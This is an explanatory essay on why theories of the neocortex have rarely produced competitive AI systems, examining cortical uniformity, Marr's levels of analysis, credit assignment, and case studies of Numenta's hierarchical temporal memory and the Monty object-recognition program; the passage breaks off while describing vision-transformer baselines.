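# Why grand theories of the cortex have rarely produced working AI systems

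## What a theory of the cortex claims, and five explanations for the poor record

The cerebral cortex is the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, involved in perception, movement, language and planning. Most of it is neocortex, where anatomists usually count six layers that differ in the size, shape and density of their nerve cells. The neocortex makes up 85% of the human brain, according to Douglas and Martin (2007). Since the 1970s, several researchers have proposed grand theories of the neocortex, which are meant to describe the general principle or algorithm of the whole sheet rather than of one area or function. Some of these researchers went on to build artificial intelligence from their theories, but few of the resulting programs matched what engineers had built by other means. There are at least five competing explanations for this.

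### One sheet, perhaps one algorithm

The cortex itself is dauntingly complex. *The neocortical circuit* (Harris and Shepherd, 2015) reports that a cubic millimetre of rodent neocortex holds about 100,000 neurons, four kilometres of axon (the fibre that carries a neuron's signals away) and a billion synapses, the junctions between cells. The cortex is also divided into areas with different jobs. Small-brained mammals have 10 to 15 of these areas, and humans may have close to 200, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. If each area ran its own algorithm, copying the human cortex could take up to 200 separate research projects.

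The American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle started from the discovery that cells stacked vertically through the cortex work together, which the National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of him, dates to 1957. In the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch, cells along a vertical line responded alike, and the responses changed abruptly about every half millimetre sideways. Mountcastle called such a patch a column, and in 1978 he proposed that modules of this kind do qualitatively the same processing everywhere in the cortex. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes him as writing that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". On this view, an area is visual because it receives input from the eyes. Jeff Hawkins, who later built software on the idea, called the 1978 article the Rosetta stone of neuroscience.

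The hypothesis now known as cortical uniformity has a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger form holds that the column is an anatomical unit of computation repeated across the cortex. The weaker form holds that a few learning rules apply throughout the cortex, and that areas specialise because their inputs differ. *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, a talk at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), sets out both forms in order to question them. Either form would help people building AI systems, because they would have only one algorithm to find. They could look for it in whichever area is easiest to study, then run many copies with different settings and inputs.

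The online essay *How uniform is the neocortex?* collects the evidence for uniformity. When experimenters fed visual signals into the auditory cortex of infant ferrets, that cortex developed into a functioning visual system. In blind people, the visual cortex helps with reading Braille and navigating by echoes. The essay also makes an indirect argument from engineering. A single general method, training artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, reached human level or better in recognising images, synthesising speech and playing Go. General learning algorithms therefore exist, which makes it more plausible that the cortex runs one. This inference is reasonable but modest, because it removes a reason for thinking uniformity impossible without showing what the cortex actually does.

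The main objection comes from Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*. They wrote that neuroscientists still had not agreed that a single repeated circuit exists, nearly four decades after Mountcastle's generation proposed one. They suspected that the cortex contains many different building blocks, somewhat like the instruction set of a microprocessor. A companion document, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), lists ten candidate computations, including working memory, the routing of information, the sequencing of events and variable binding (tying a placeholder such as "subject of the sentence" to a particular word). It also lists differences between areas. For example, cells in the prefrontal cortex carry up to 23 times as many dendritic spines, the small bumps that receive signals, as cells in the primary visual areas,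 and neurons in frontal cortex are much more likely to connect back to one another. Marcus and colleagues point out that the ferret experiments swapped only primary sensory areas, which may well resemble each other. Even then, the rewired cortex kept some of its auditory character and supported only imperfect vision. They knew of no published success in sending visual input to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex.

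One of their supporting arguments has weakened since 2014, when they could say that uniform artificial networks had made little progress in reasoning and language. Large language models have since made a great deal of progress in both. The anatomical differences between cortical areas remain, and the dispute is over how to interpret them. Harris and Shepherd compare cortical areas to hands and feet, which share a plan of bones and muscles and differ mostly in proportions, though those proportions suit hands to grasping and feet to walking. If cortical areas differ in this way, a builder can treat the differences as settings on one algorithm. But if some areas follow different wiring or learning rules, a program copied from the visual cortex will lack whatever the frontal cortex does.

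The idea of the column has held up less well than the idea of uniformity. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, review seven decades of work and find the same problems recurring. Stained tissue shows no boundary between one column and the next. For the much thinner "minicolumn" that Mountcastle proposed later, 90% of synapses connect with neurons more than 100 micrometres away. Many areas show no columnar pattern of responses. Some species lack particular kinds of column without any apparent loss. Rats, for example, have cells that respond sharply to the orientation of an edge, but no orientation columns. Researchers who still want a common unit now mostly speak of a "canonical microcircuit", a typical pattern of connections between cell types with no fixed borders. Douglas and Martin, who have worked on such circuits for years, admit that finding the fundamental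 one "has proved elusive". The cortex could still be uniform without columns, because a learning rule doesn't need boundaries, but their absence would be a more serious problem for a theory that gives the column a specific job.

### Right at one level, silent at the next

A claim such as "the cortex constantly predicts its next input" may be true without specifying an algorithm that a programmer could implement. David Marr, a vision scientist who had published his own theory of the neocortex in 1970, provided the standard framework for explaining why. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, distinguished four levels for describing an information-processing system, which later writers usually merge into three: what the system computes, what algorithm it uses, and what hardware runs the algorithm.

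Marr's example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its component frequencies. The mathematics defines the result without referring to any machine. At the next level down, several procedures can produce that result. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the fast Fourier transform, while one with a laser and photographic plates can get the same answer optically. Nobody could tell from the definition alone which procedure a given device uses, or from a complete list of its parts that it is computing a Fourier transform.

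A theory of the cortex can be too abstract or too narrowly focused on low-level mechanisms. "The cortex predicts" is a top-level claim that leaves open how the cortex represents a prediction, what happens when the prediction fails, and which synapses change as a result. Hebbian learning, the idea that connections strengthen between cells that are active together, has the opposite problem. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, grants that it agrees with well-established data on calcium and synaptic change, but calls it "essentially a non-starter" as a computation because nothing suggests that it can train a network many layers deep. O'Reilly is defending a rival theory, but the criticism does not depend on that theory. *Towards Identifying the Systems-Level Primitives of Cortex by In-Circuit Testing* (2018) similarly argues that nobody could understand a mobile phone by studying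 single bits, and that a useful theory of the cortex has to describe tasks at levels between the neuron and behaviour.

In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012), Poggio, who had worked out the original scheme with Marr, proposed adding learning as a level above the other three. A builder who knows how a system learns to recognise objects can reproduce the skill without knowing which algorithm the system ends up with. This matters here because uniformity is above all a claim about learning. The same paper shows that a theorist's taste can be a poor guide to which engineering approaches will succeed. Poggio thought that deep learning networks were probably "just a distraction" because, following Marr, he held that a neural network theory is worthless until one knows which functions it should implement and why. Deep networks became the dominant technology in AI without anyone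 settling that question first.

### Credit assignment, and what counts as working

A "working AI system" here means a program that does a task at least as well as the best available alternative, or does it with fewer resources. A network that reads 95% of handwritten digits correctly doesn't meet this standard if a simpler method reads 99% with the same resources. The standard is deliberately an engineering one, so a program can meet it without resembling the cortex at all, and reproducing recordings from real neurons in fine detail is not enough.

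Most systems that meet the standard today learned their abilities, and any learning system with more than one layer has to solve the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which connections should change, and by how much, when the output is wrong. For example, a network might have one input, two middle cells and one output. The input is 1 and reaches each middle cell through a connection of strength 1, so both middle cells have the value 1. The first connects to the output with strength 3 and the second with strength −1, so the output is 3 − 1 = 2, but the correct answer is 1.

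Backpropagation, the standard method in AI, starts from the error (here 2 − 1 = 1) and works backwards, using calculus to find how much each connection influenced the output. A small increase in the first incoming connection raises the output by three times as much, because the signal then passes through a strength of 3. A small increase in the second lowers the output by the same amount, because its signal passes through a strength of −1. Each outgoing connection has an influence of 1, the activity of the cell behind it. The method multiplies each influence by the error and a small step size, then subtracts the result from the connection's strength. With a step size of 0.05, the incoming connections go from 1 and 1 to 0.85 and 1.05, and the outgoing ones from 3 and −1 to 2.95 and −1.05. The output drops to about 1.4, which removes more than half of the error in one step.

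A Hebbian rule would do badly on the same problem. Both middle cells are equally active, so it would strengthen both incoming connections by the same amount. If each increased to 1.05, the output would rise to 2.1, further from the target. The rule uses only information available at the connection, and nothing there distinguishes the helpful cell from the harmful one.

Backpropagation is awkward for brain theorists because the correct change to the first incoming connection depends on the strength of a later connection, the 3, and a real synapse has no obvious access to that. O'Reilly traces the widespread belief that the brain cannot do backpropagation to a sceptical 1989 article by Francis Crick, and regards the belief as mistaken. In O'Reilly's account, the cortex first settles into a prediction, the actual outcome then arrives, and each synapse changes according to the difference between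 the two states. This fits an experiment on neurons in a dish, in which connections strengthened when activity rose from 25 to 50 pulses a second within a fifth of a second, weakened when it fell from 50 to 25, and stayed the same when it was steady at either rate. A plain Hebbian rule would have predicted the most strengthening at a constant 50. The experiment is evidence about single synapses, and doesn't show whether a whole network of them approximates backpropagation well enough to learn hard tasks. O'Reilly also judges that no other method has been able to replace backpropagation in the most capable systems. A cortical theory that doesn't explain credit assignment therefore lacks the part that has mattered most in practice.

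### Five explanations and what each predicts

The underspecification explanation is that the theories leave out steps a programmer needs, so the programmer has to invent most of the finished program. *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*, a post from the software research company Galois, places the gap between detailed knowledge of single neurons and broad models of brain regions, which do not readily translate into algorithms. If this were the main obstacle, two teams starting from the same theory should write quite different programs. Ablation (removing one part at a time to measure its contribution) should show that the performance comes from parts that are not in the theory.

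*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, offers a good reply. Decades of work have not fully explained a circuit of thirty-odd neurons in the crustacean gut, yet its job is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. A builder needs the useful function and can skip the biological detail. This reply is harder to apply to the cortex because the grand theories disagree about what a patch of cortex does, whereas the gut circuit's function was plain from the start.

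The resources explanation is that the theories are sound but have had too little computing power, suitable hardware or engineering effort. A commenter on the same essay argues that the cortical algorithm would probably work poorly in a brain a hundred times smaller, because it needs massive parallel computation. The history of deep learning gives this explanation some support, since most of the standard tools already existed in the 1990s but took off only with far more computing power. If the explanation is right, performance should rise steadily as compute and engineering increase, and fast enough to narrow the gap with a baseline that receives the same increase. A score that levels off early counts heavily against it, as does a large budget that has produced little.

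Defenders of a system that loses on standard tests often offer the benchmark explanation, which is that the tests measure the wrong thing. This can be correct. For example, a test of accuracy on a fixed set of photographs doesn't measure whether a system can learn continuously, from few examples, or on little energy. If the explanation is right, the system should clearly beat a baseline tuned with equal care on tasks that require those strengths, and outsiders should be able to repeat the result. The evidence is much stronger if the researchers chose the task before seeing the scores, because almost any program can beat the others on some task.

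The wrong-theory explanation is that the theories misdescribe the cortex, so a faithful implementation cannot do what the cortex does. If so, experiments should contradict the theories' specific claims, as they have contradicted the claim that columns are separate, identical modules. Programs should also improve as their builders depart from the theory and get worse when they return to it. Engineering success would not fully refute this explanation, because a mistaken account of the brain can still lead to a useful program.

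The last explanation, flexibility, is that supporters can adjust a theory to fit almost any finding, so evidence neither corrects the theory nor guides someone trying to build a system from it. Stone (1997) raised this worry about Phillips and Singer's proposal that one computational principle underlies everything the neocortex does. Stone found the idea "seductive and compelling" and the supporting evidence plentiful, but could not see how anyone might unambiguously refute it. If this explanation is right, the literature should contain many after-the-fact explanations and few risky predictions, and several incompatible programs should all count as implementations of the same theory. Flexibility differs from underspecification, because a theory with missing steps can still make a claim that one experiment could refute. A flexible theory may rule out nothing even if its equations are complete.

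More than one of these explanations can be true, and some of them produce the same symptoms. A score that stops improving with more compute may mean that the theory is wrong, or that the programmer filled a gap in a good theory with a weak part. Too little money can keep a theory vague, because working out the missing steps is expensive, and vagueness can put off funders. Different theories may also have failed for different reasons. One may have been precise but wrong, and another roughly right but never built at a useful size.

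## Hierarchical temporal memory: a theory of sequence learning turned into a product

Jeff Hawkins, who had founded the handheld-computer company Palm, set out a theory of the neocortex in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the science journalist Sandra Blakeslee. A year later he co-founded Numenta to build software from the theory. Numenta used the name hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) for two very different versions of the software. HTM is a useful first case because Numenta published both the algorithm and the code, and outsiders have rerun one of its main tests.

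### From the book to the first program

The book's central claim is that the cortex remembers sequences and uses them to predict what comes next. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (Ferrier, 2014) summarises the theory as a hierarchy of regions with signals running both up and down. Each region learns which inputs occur together and in what order, and sends predictions to the regions below, where they bias how new input is interpreted. While the input matches its predictions, the region sends up a steady pattern that identifies the whole sequence. A region that had learned a tune, for example, would keep sending the same pattern while the notes changed, so higher regions would deal with longer stretches of time. Hawkins extended the account to movement, treating a motor command as a prediction that the body then fulfils by moving.

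In Marr's terms, this mostly describes what the cortex computes. Numenta's engineers had to work out the algorithm themselves, and did so twice.

Dileep George, who later built a different cortical system elsewhere, did much of the work on the first version, released in 2007. *A respectful critique of the Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM) concept*, a blog post from April of that year, describes how the demonstration program learned to recognise simple black-and-white line drawings. Each unit at the bottom of the hierarchy received a patch of four by four pixels. It first stored every distinct patch, then counted how often each patch followed each other patch as the drawings moved, and grouped patches that often followed one another. An L-shaped corner and the same corner shifted by one pixel ended up in the same group, because one tended to turn into the other. Units at different levels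 then exchanged probabilities, using Bayes' rule to combine evidence from below with expectations from above.

The blogger admired the design but doubted that it would scale. A four-by-four patch can take 65,536 forms, and 150 were enough for the program only because the drawings consisted of clean right angles. Curves, dirt or shades of grey would have required many more. Ferrier adds that each level had to stop learning before the next could start, so the program could not learn continuously as a real cortex does.

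Numenta replaced this algorithm in 2010 with one that could learn continuously and that much more closely resembled cells and dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals. But the new algorithm dropped the exchange of probabilities, and with it all signals from higher levels to lower ones. A result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the other. The switch also fits the underspecification explanation, since one company used the same theory to produce two programs with little code or mathematics in common.

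### How the later algorithm works

Hawkins and Ahmad (2016) gave the fullest statement of the second version in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses*. They started from a puzzle about pyramidal cells, the most common excitatory neurons in the neocortex. Each has thousands of synapses, but most are so far from the cell body that one alone has almost no effect on it. Experiments had shown that when 8 to 20 neighbouring synapses on a dendrite are active together, the dendrite produces a local spike. This usually doesn't make the cell fire, but it brings the cell closer to firing. Hawkins and Ahmad proposed that this half-excited state is a prediction, meaning that the cell has detected a situation in which it usually becomes active next.

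The program implements this in several steps. An encoder first converts each input into a long string of bits, with similar inputs sharing some of the bits that are on. *Hierarchical Temporal Memory and Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction* (Struye and Latré, 2020) gives an example in which every whole number switches on five neighbouring bits, so 1 shares bits with 3, and 3 with 6, but 1 and 6 share none. Programmers have to design an encoder for each kind of data, with little guidance from the theory.

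The next component, the spatial pooler, converts that string into a fixed-size code. The pooler has 2,048 columns, each with potential connections to a random half of the input bits. Each connection has a "permanence" between 0 and 1 and carries a signal only when its permanence is above a threshold, typically 0.5. The program counts how many active bits reach each column, switches on the 40 or so columns with the highest counts (about 2%), and switches off the rest. It then raises the permanence of the winning columns' connections to active bits and lowers that of their other connections, so columns gradually specialise in common patterns.

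Codes this sparse are hard to confuse with one another. Hawkins and Ahmad considered a population of 200,000 cells with 2,000 active, and a dendrite with synapses to ten of the active ones. If the dendrite responds only when all ten are active, the chance that a different random pattern triggers it is about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. A dendrite can therefore recognise a large pattern from a small sample. By their rough estimate, a cell with 6,000 synapses could recognise about 300 patterns.

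So far the code represents only the current input. To represent what came before, the program divides each column into 32 cells. Suppose it has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY. The letter C switches on the same columns in both sequences but different cells within them, so the program can predict D if the sequence began with A and Y if it began with X.

Each cell makes predictions through up to 128 dendritic segments, which receive connections from other cells in the layer. If more than about 15 connected synapses on any one segment come from active cells, the cell enters the predictive state. When the next input switches on a column, only the column's predictive cells fire. If the column has none, all 32 of its cells fire, which marks the input as unexpected. If the network receives only BC, without the first letter, it activates both sets of cells and predicts both D and Y.

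Learning uses only information available at the segment. When a cell fires after being in the predictive state, the program strengthens the synapses that contributed to the prediction and weakens the inactive ones on the same segment. When a column fires unexpectedly, the program trains the cell whose segment came closest to predicting the input. In Numenta's main tests, a new synapse starts at a permanence of 0.21 and gains 0.1 with each repetition, so after three repetitions it passes the threshold of 0.5 and begins to count toward predictions. A wrong prediction lowers the permanence of the responsible synapses by 0.01.

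This is a Hebbian rule with an important improvement, because it depends on whether a prediction came true. It still avoids the hard part of credit assignment, which is getting errors from a later layer back to an earlier one, because the network has only one layer of learned sequence connections. Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, acknowledge that they did not derive the rule by minimising an error and that other formulas might do as well or better. To get a number out of the network, such as a forecast of demand, they added a small conventional classifier, which does learn by reducing its error.

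Numenta's main application was spotting anomalies in streams of data, such as the load on a server. The basic anomaly score is the share of active columns that the network did not predict:

anomaly score = 1 − (active columns that were predicted ÷ all active columns)

If 40 columns are active and 30 of them were predicted, the anomaly score is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. A perfectly predicted input scores 0 and a complete surprise scores 1. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) explains that the detector then compares this score with the mean and spread of recent scores and raises an alarm only if it is unusual. A score of 0.25 is therefore more significant in a stream whose scores normally stay near 0 than in an erratic one.

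### The taxi test and its rerun

Cui and colleagues, all at Numenta, compared HTM with several standard methods. The strongest was long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that carries information from one time step to the next through learned gates and trains by backpropagation. The models had to predict the last symbol of artificial sequences, separated by random symbols, from context that began several symbols earlier. HTM reached perfect accuracy after a single pass through the data, while an LSTM needed repeated training on a long stretch of stored data to do the same. When the experimenters swapped the sequences' endings, both HTM and an LSTM that updated at every step adapted quickly.

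Cui and colleagues also reported weaknesses in HTM. When a random symbol replaced one inside a sequence, the network lost the context and its accuracy fell to about 50%. On a standard test of artificial grammar learning, HTM scored 98.4% and LSTM scored 100%.

In their real-world test, Cui and colleagues forecast demand for New York taxis two and a half hours ahead, using passenger counts for each half-hour. They kept HTM's settings from the artificial task, but tuned the LSTM and two other neural networks by hand and used an automatic package to fit ARIMA, a classical statistical method. HTM and LSTM had similar errors, and both did much better than the rest. The researchers then altered the data from 1 April onward, cutting weekday morning traffic by 20% and raising late-evening traffic by 20%. HTM's error came back down in about two weeks, while LSTM's stayed high for much longer.

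In insideHPC's *Numenta Brings Brain Theory to Machine Learning in New Paper* (2016), Hawkins described the work as progress towards bridging neuroscience and AI, and predicted that principles from the brain would be "essential for creating intelligent machines". A tie with a 20-cell LSTM modestly supported that prediction, though a tie without any tuning would still have been a respectable result.

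An independent rerun did not reproduce the tie. Struye and Latré, at the University of Antwerp, found that the original LSTM had a serious handicap. After each weekly retraining, the program restarted it with an empty memory and didn't feed it the preceding data again, so its forecasts were inaccurate for a while. They fixed this, modernised the training and searched systematically for good settings. They also tried to tune HTM, without success, and switched off its parts one at a time. They measured error relative to a naive forecast that repeats the figure from 24 hours earlier, so a score of 1 matches the naive forecast and lower is better.

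| Program | Error | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| HTM, complete | 0.515 | 276 |
| HTM without the spatial pooler | 0.777 | 511 |
| HTM without the sequence memory | 0.478 | 72 |
| HTM without either | 0.695 | 24 |
| LSTM, tuned for accuracy | 0.324 | 483 |
| LSTM, tuned for speed | 0.331 | 50 |

HTM fails on this task by the standard of a working AI system. The best LSTM's error was 32% lower than the best HTM's, and the fast LSTM beat every competitive version of HTM on both accuracy and time. The comparison slightly favors LSTM, because the search for good settings used 2,000 data points that also count towards these errors. On later data that the search did not use, the gap is still 27%.

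The third row of the table, which is more important for the theory, shows that removing the sequence memory improved the forecasts and made the program almost four times faster. The sequence memory, with its predictive cells and dendrites, is the central part of what Hawkins and Ahmad proposed about the cortex. The remaining program consisted of an encoder that supplied the day and the time, a pooler that made the code sparse, and a conventional classifier. The original tie with LSTM therefore provided almost no evidence about whether the cortical theory was right.

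HTM's sequence memory did work on the artificial sequences, which require memory. On the taxi data, the best LSTM in the rerun didn't use its memory either. Struye and Latré gave it a window of recent readings all at once and wiped its internal state after each forecast. Taxi demand follows the clock and the calendar so closely that neither program needed to remember a sequence. When Struye and Latré withheld the day and time, HTM's error rose to 1.93, almost twice that of the naive forecast, while LSTM's was only 0.364. But they ran this test on HTM without its sequence memory, the one part that might have helped.

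HTM's quick recovery after the change in April is the best remaining evidence for it in the taxi data. Even that is uncertain, because the LSTM in that comparison presumably had the same fault after each retraining.

### A benchmark from the company that won it

Numenta also built its own test for anomaly detection, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which its employees Lavin and Ahmad presented in 2015. It contains 58 files with 365,551 data points in all, including server loads, machine temperatures and social media activity, and people labelled the anomalies by hand. Numenta had good reason to build it, because ordinary accuracy measures give no credit for early warning, and an engineer would much rather know about a failing machine before it breaks.

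The benchmark draws a window around each anomaly. A detector earns up to one point for its first alarm in a window, and the earlier that alarm, the more it earns. It loses points for false alarms and missed windows. In one of Lavin and Ahmad's examples, an early detection earns almost 1 point and three false alarms subtract about 0.31 in total, leaving a score of 0.69. They then rescale the total so that a detector that never raises an alarm gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

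HTM scored 64.7, compared with 47.1 for Twitter's detector, 35.7 for Skyline, from the online marketplace Etsy, and 16.8 for random guessing. HTM was also the only one of the three detectors to detect a subtle change in a machine's temperature before a catastrophic failure. These are respectable results, but the company had chosen the data, written the labelling and scoring rules, and compared its own program with only two statistical detectors. No other neural network was tested. A later company paper, *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (2016), added more detectors, including a Bayesian method for detecting sudden shifts, but used the same benchmark.

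Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, criticized this benchmark along with those from Yahoo, NASA and another laboratory. They found that a single line of simple code, such as one that flags unusually large jumps, could solve most of the Numenta examples. Some of the labels also looked arbitrary. The benchmark's file of New York taxi data has five official anomalies, including Thanksgiving, Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh counted at least seven more events that deserved a label just as much, including Independence Day, Labor Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict officers over the death of Eric Garner. A detector that flagged these events would be penalized for false alarms. The official marathon anomaly was actually caused by the clocks changing on the same day.

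Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning all four benchmarks and discounting papers that relied on them. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) still cites their objection as a reason to doubt the standard datasets. The criticism removes the main evidence that HTM was better than simpler methods, but it does not show that HTM is a bad detector. Wu and Keogh said that a method can be useful even if its test was too easy, and they were equally sceptical of deep learning papers that used the same data. Struye and Latré, despite their results on forecasting, called HTM a competent tool for anomaly detection.

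Numenta designed its benchmark to test the strengths it claimed for HTM, including continuous learning and early warning, but the benchmark was too easy and too badly labelled to demonstrate them. To show that these flaws hid HTM's strengths, Numenta would need a good result on harder data against strong competitors, which HTM doesn't have.

### What the program left out

By 2016, hierarchical temporal memory was being tested without a hierarchy. Cui and colleagues used a single region and ignored feedback from higher ones. Hawkins and Ahmad suggested that feedback arriving at a cell's topmost dendrites might prepare it for a whole sequence at once, but they left these connections out of their simulation. The published tests also did not use the steady "names" that regions were supposed to pass upwards, on which the 2004 account of abstraction depended.

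Ferrier noted that the first version of HTM also made no attempt to model the cortex's motor output, and that people had used HTM almost entirely to classify patterns, the kind of work done by the back of the brain. The frontal cortex also represents goals, chooses between strategies and holds back inappropriate responses. Ferrier argued that if HTM were the universal cortical algorithm, it should work equally well for those functions. The published program could not represent a goal or choose an action to reach one. It recorded the order of events but not the time between them, and speech and coordinated movement both require that timing.

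These gaps make it hard to say that HTM tested the theory in *On Intelligence*. It tested one component, a memory for sequences, on data streams with few variables. Cui and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether it could handle speech or video. The resources explanation therefore remains possible, but no published curve shows HTM catching up with its competitors as it grows, and Numenta had more than a decade and venture capital to produce one.

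The flexibility explanation fits the 2016 theory poorly, because Hawkins and Ahmad listed predictions that experiments could contradict. For example, an unexpected input should activate many cells within a minicolumn together, and an axon should rarely form more than one synapse on the same stretch of dendrite. They were more flexible about minicolumns, saying that any small group of cells with shared inputs and mutual inhibition would do. That protects the theory from the doubts about columns but gives up a link with Mountcastle's anatomy. They also acknowledged having no specific proposal for how cells in a group could excite one another while learning and inhibit one another while predicting.

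Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made the same distinction between the general idea and the algorithm. The Register's 2014 article *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex* quoted him as crediting Hawkins with "great insights" about the brain's computations but calling his algorithmic contributions "disappointing". Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, said that deep learning had not yet found a satisfactory way to learn from sequences. Hawkins was right that this was a central problem. Large language models have since shown how much a system can learn by predicting the next item in a sequence, but they are trained by backpropagation through many layers, which HTM was designed to avoid.

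In the same article, Hinton advised starting with methods that work and making them more like the brain only where that helps. Numenta eventually moved in this direction. From about 2019, its researchers applied sparsity to standard neural networks to make them more robust to noise and reduce the computation they needed. They kept most connections and most cells at zero and trained the rest with backpropagation. In 2023 the company reused NuPIC, the name of its HTM code, for a product for running language models on ordinary processors. Sparsity was the easiest HTM idea to transfer because it needs neither predictive dendrites nor a local learning rule. Meanwhile, Hawkins's work on the cortex had moved on to the Thousand Brains Theory, in which movement is central to learning.

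## Monty: the Thousand Brains Theory tested on household objects

According to Hawkins's later theory, the Thousand Brains Theory, every cortical column learns whole objects, a much bigger job than remembering sequences. Hawkins and colleagues at Numenta developed the theory in papers from 2017 onward and in the book *A Thousand Brains* (2021). A column that serves one fingertip receives touch input from only a small patch of a mug at a time. But if it also tracks where the fingertip is on the mug, it can combine touch with movement to build a map of the rim, the handle and the base. The map has a reference frame, or coordinate system, fixed to the mug, so it still works when the mug turns. Thousands of columns hold overlapping maps like this and reach agreement on what the body is sensing, which is how the theory got its name.

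The idea is based on grid cells, neurons outside the neocortex that fire in a regular spatial pattern as an animal moves. Hawkins proposed that every column contains something similar. The theory also relies on evidence that columns throughout the cortex send signals to motor regions, so that no region is purely sensory. Its boldest claim is that the cortex stores all knowledge in reference frames, even knowledge of abstract subjects such as mathematics. The theory depends on the column being a working unit, so the missing boundaries between columns are a problem.

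Monty, named after Mountcastle, is the first program built on the theory. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) published the first measurements of its performance in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, testing how well it recognises household objects and works out which way they are turned.

### How the program recognises a mug

Monty's sensor in these experiments is a simulated camera, zoomed in on the object's surface, that records colour and depth in a patch of 64 by 64 pixels. A sensor module reduces each patch to a description of its central point: its position in three-dimensional space, which way the surface faces there, the directions in which the surface curves most and least, and optional details such as colour. All of Monty's modules exchange messages in this format, so a touch sensor could in principle replace the camera.

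A learning module, Monty's counterpart to a column, stores these descriptions. During training, the experimenters give it the object's name and true rotation. As the sensor scans the surface, the module tracks the sensor's location on the object by adding up its movements. At each location, the module records the surface's orientation and colour in a map of the object. When the object reappears at another rotation, the module rotates the new points to line up with the old ones and adds them to the same map.

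Leadholm and colleagues call this the simplest possible form of Hebbian learning, because it links a sensation to whatever location is active at that moment. One exposure is enough, and storing a new point leaves every other map unchanged. The method also avoids credit assignment, because the label identifies the map to change and no hidden layers separate the observation from the stored point.

To recognise an object, the module keeps thousands of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, a rotation, a location on the object and an evidence score. It creates the initial hypotheses from its first observation. Suppose a stored point on the mug's handle faces north in the mug's own coordinates, and the sensor detects a surface facing east. If the sensor is at that point, the mug must have made a quarter-turn. The surface's curvature helps determine how far the mug has also spun around that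 direction. On a flat patch, curvature doesn't help, so the program has to create several candidate rotations. Because Monty calculates rotations, it can find one that never occurred in training.

Each movement then tests the hypotheses:

new location on the map = old location + the sensor's movement, turned to match the hypothesised rotation

If the sensor moves four centimetres to the right, for example, the module shifts the hypothesised location four centimetres across the mug if the hypothesis has the mug upright, or along the mug's height if it has the mug lying on its side. The module then compares the new observation with the points stored nearby, raising the hypothesis's score for a good match and lowering it if the surface has the wrong orientation. A colour mismatch never lowers the score, because the team wanted shape to matter more than colour, as it does for people. The program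 stops when one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin, or after a maximum number of steps, such as 500. If several rotations of the same object stay tied, it reports that the object is symmetrical.

Several learning modules can share their evidence by voting. Suppose one module's best hypothesis puts its sensor on the mug's rim, and a second sensor is eight centimetres lower. The first module adds that displacement to its own location and sends the result to the second module, which raises its scores for hypotheses near that point. If the point falls in empty space on the second module's map, the vote supports no hypothesis there. The modules therefore have to agree on how the object is positioned as well as what it is.

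Monty also chooses some of its movements. An eye-like version swivels in place to scan the visible surface at random, while a finger-like version moves along the surface and follows features such as a rim. Both can use a "hypothesis-testing policy", which lines up the maps of the two most likely objects and finds the point on the first that is farthest from the second. If the first is a mug and the second is a soup can, that point is on the mug's handle. The simulated sensor then jumps straight there, but a real robot would have to plan a path.

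### Results on 77 objects

The YCB dataset, a common benchmark in robotics, contains 77 household objects. Monty trained on 14 rotations of each object, corresponding to the six faces and eight corners of a cube. It then explored the objects one at a time in a simulator, with no clutter.

| Test condition | Objects recognised | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Training rotations, no noise | 98.6% | 0° |
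| Training rotations, noisy measurements | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations, no noise | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, noise and every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise included random errors with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres in location and 2 degrees in surface orientation, and Monty had trained without noise. The last row is the most impressive, since many household objects are hard for people to tell apart without their colours and labels. The rotation figures slightly understate the error because they cover only objects that Monty recognised correctly. For symmetrical objects, Leadholm and colleagues measured the error from the nearest equivalent rotation, which is reasonable for something like a plain can.

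Some parts of the design contributed much more than others. With the finger-like sensor, the hypothesis-testing policy raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. Voting between modules, the feature that gives the theory its name, greatly reduced the number of steps but left accuracy about the same, because a single module could already recognise the objects.

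For comparison, Leadholm and colleagues trained vision transformers (ViTs), neural networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. For each training rotation, the ViTs received one 224-by-224-pixel image of the whole object in colour and depth, and they learned to output its name and rotation. The main baseline had about 86 million parameters and had already trained on 14 million labelled colour photographs from ImageNet. The team added an input for depth and trained the whole network for 25 passes through the YCB images. A second ViT started from random parameters and made 75 passes, and a third made one, to match Monty's single exposure. The team searched extensively for good settings but did not add altered copies of the images to the training set, a standard way to help a network learn from little data.

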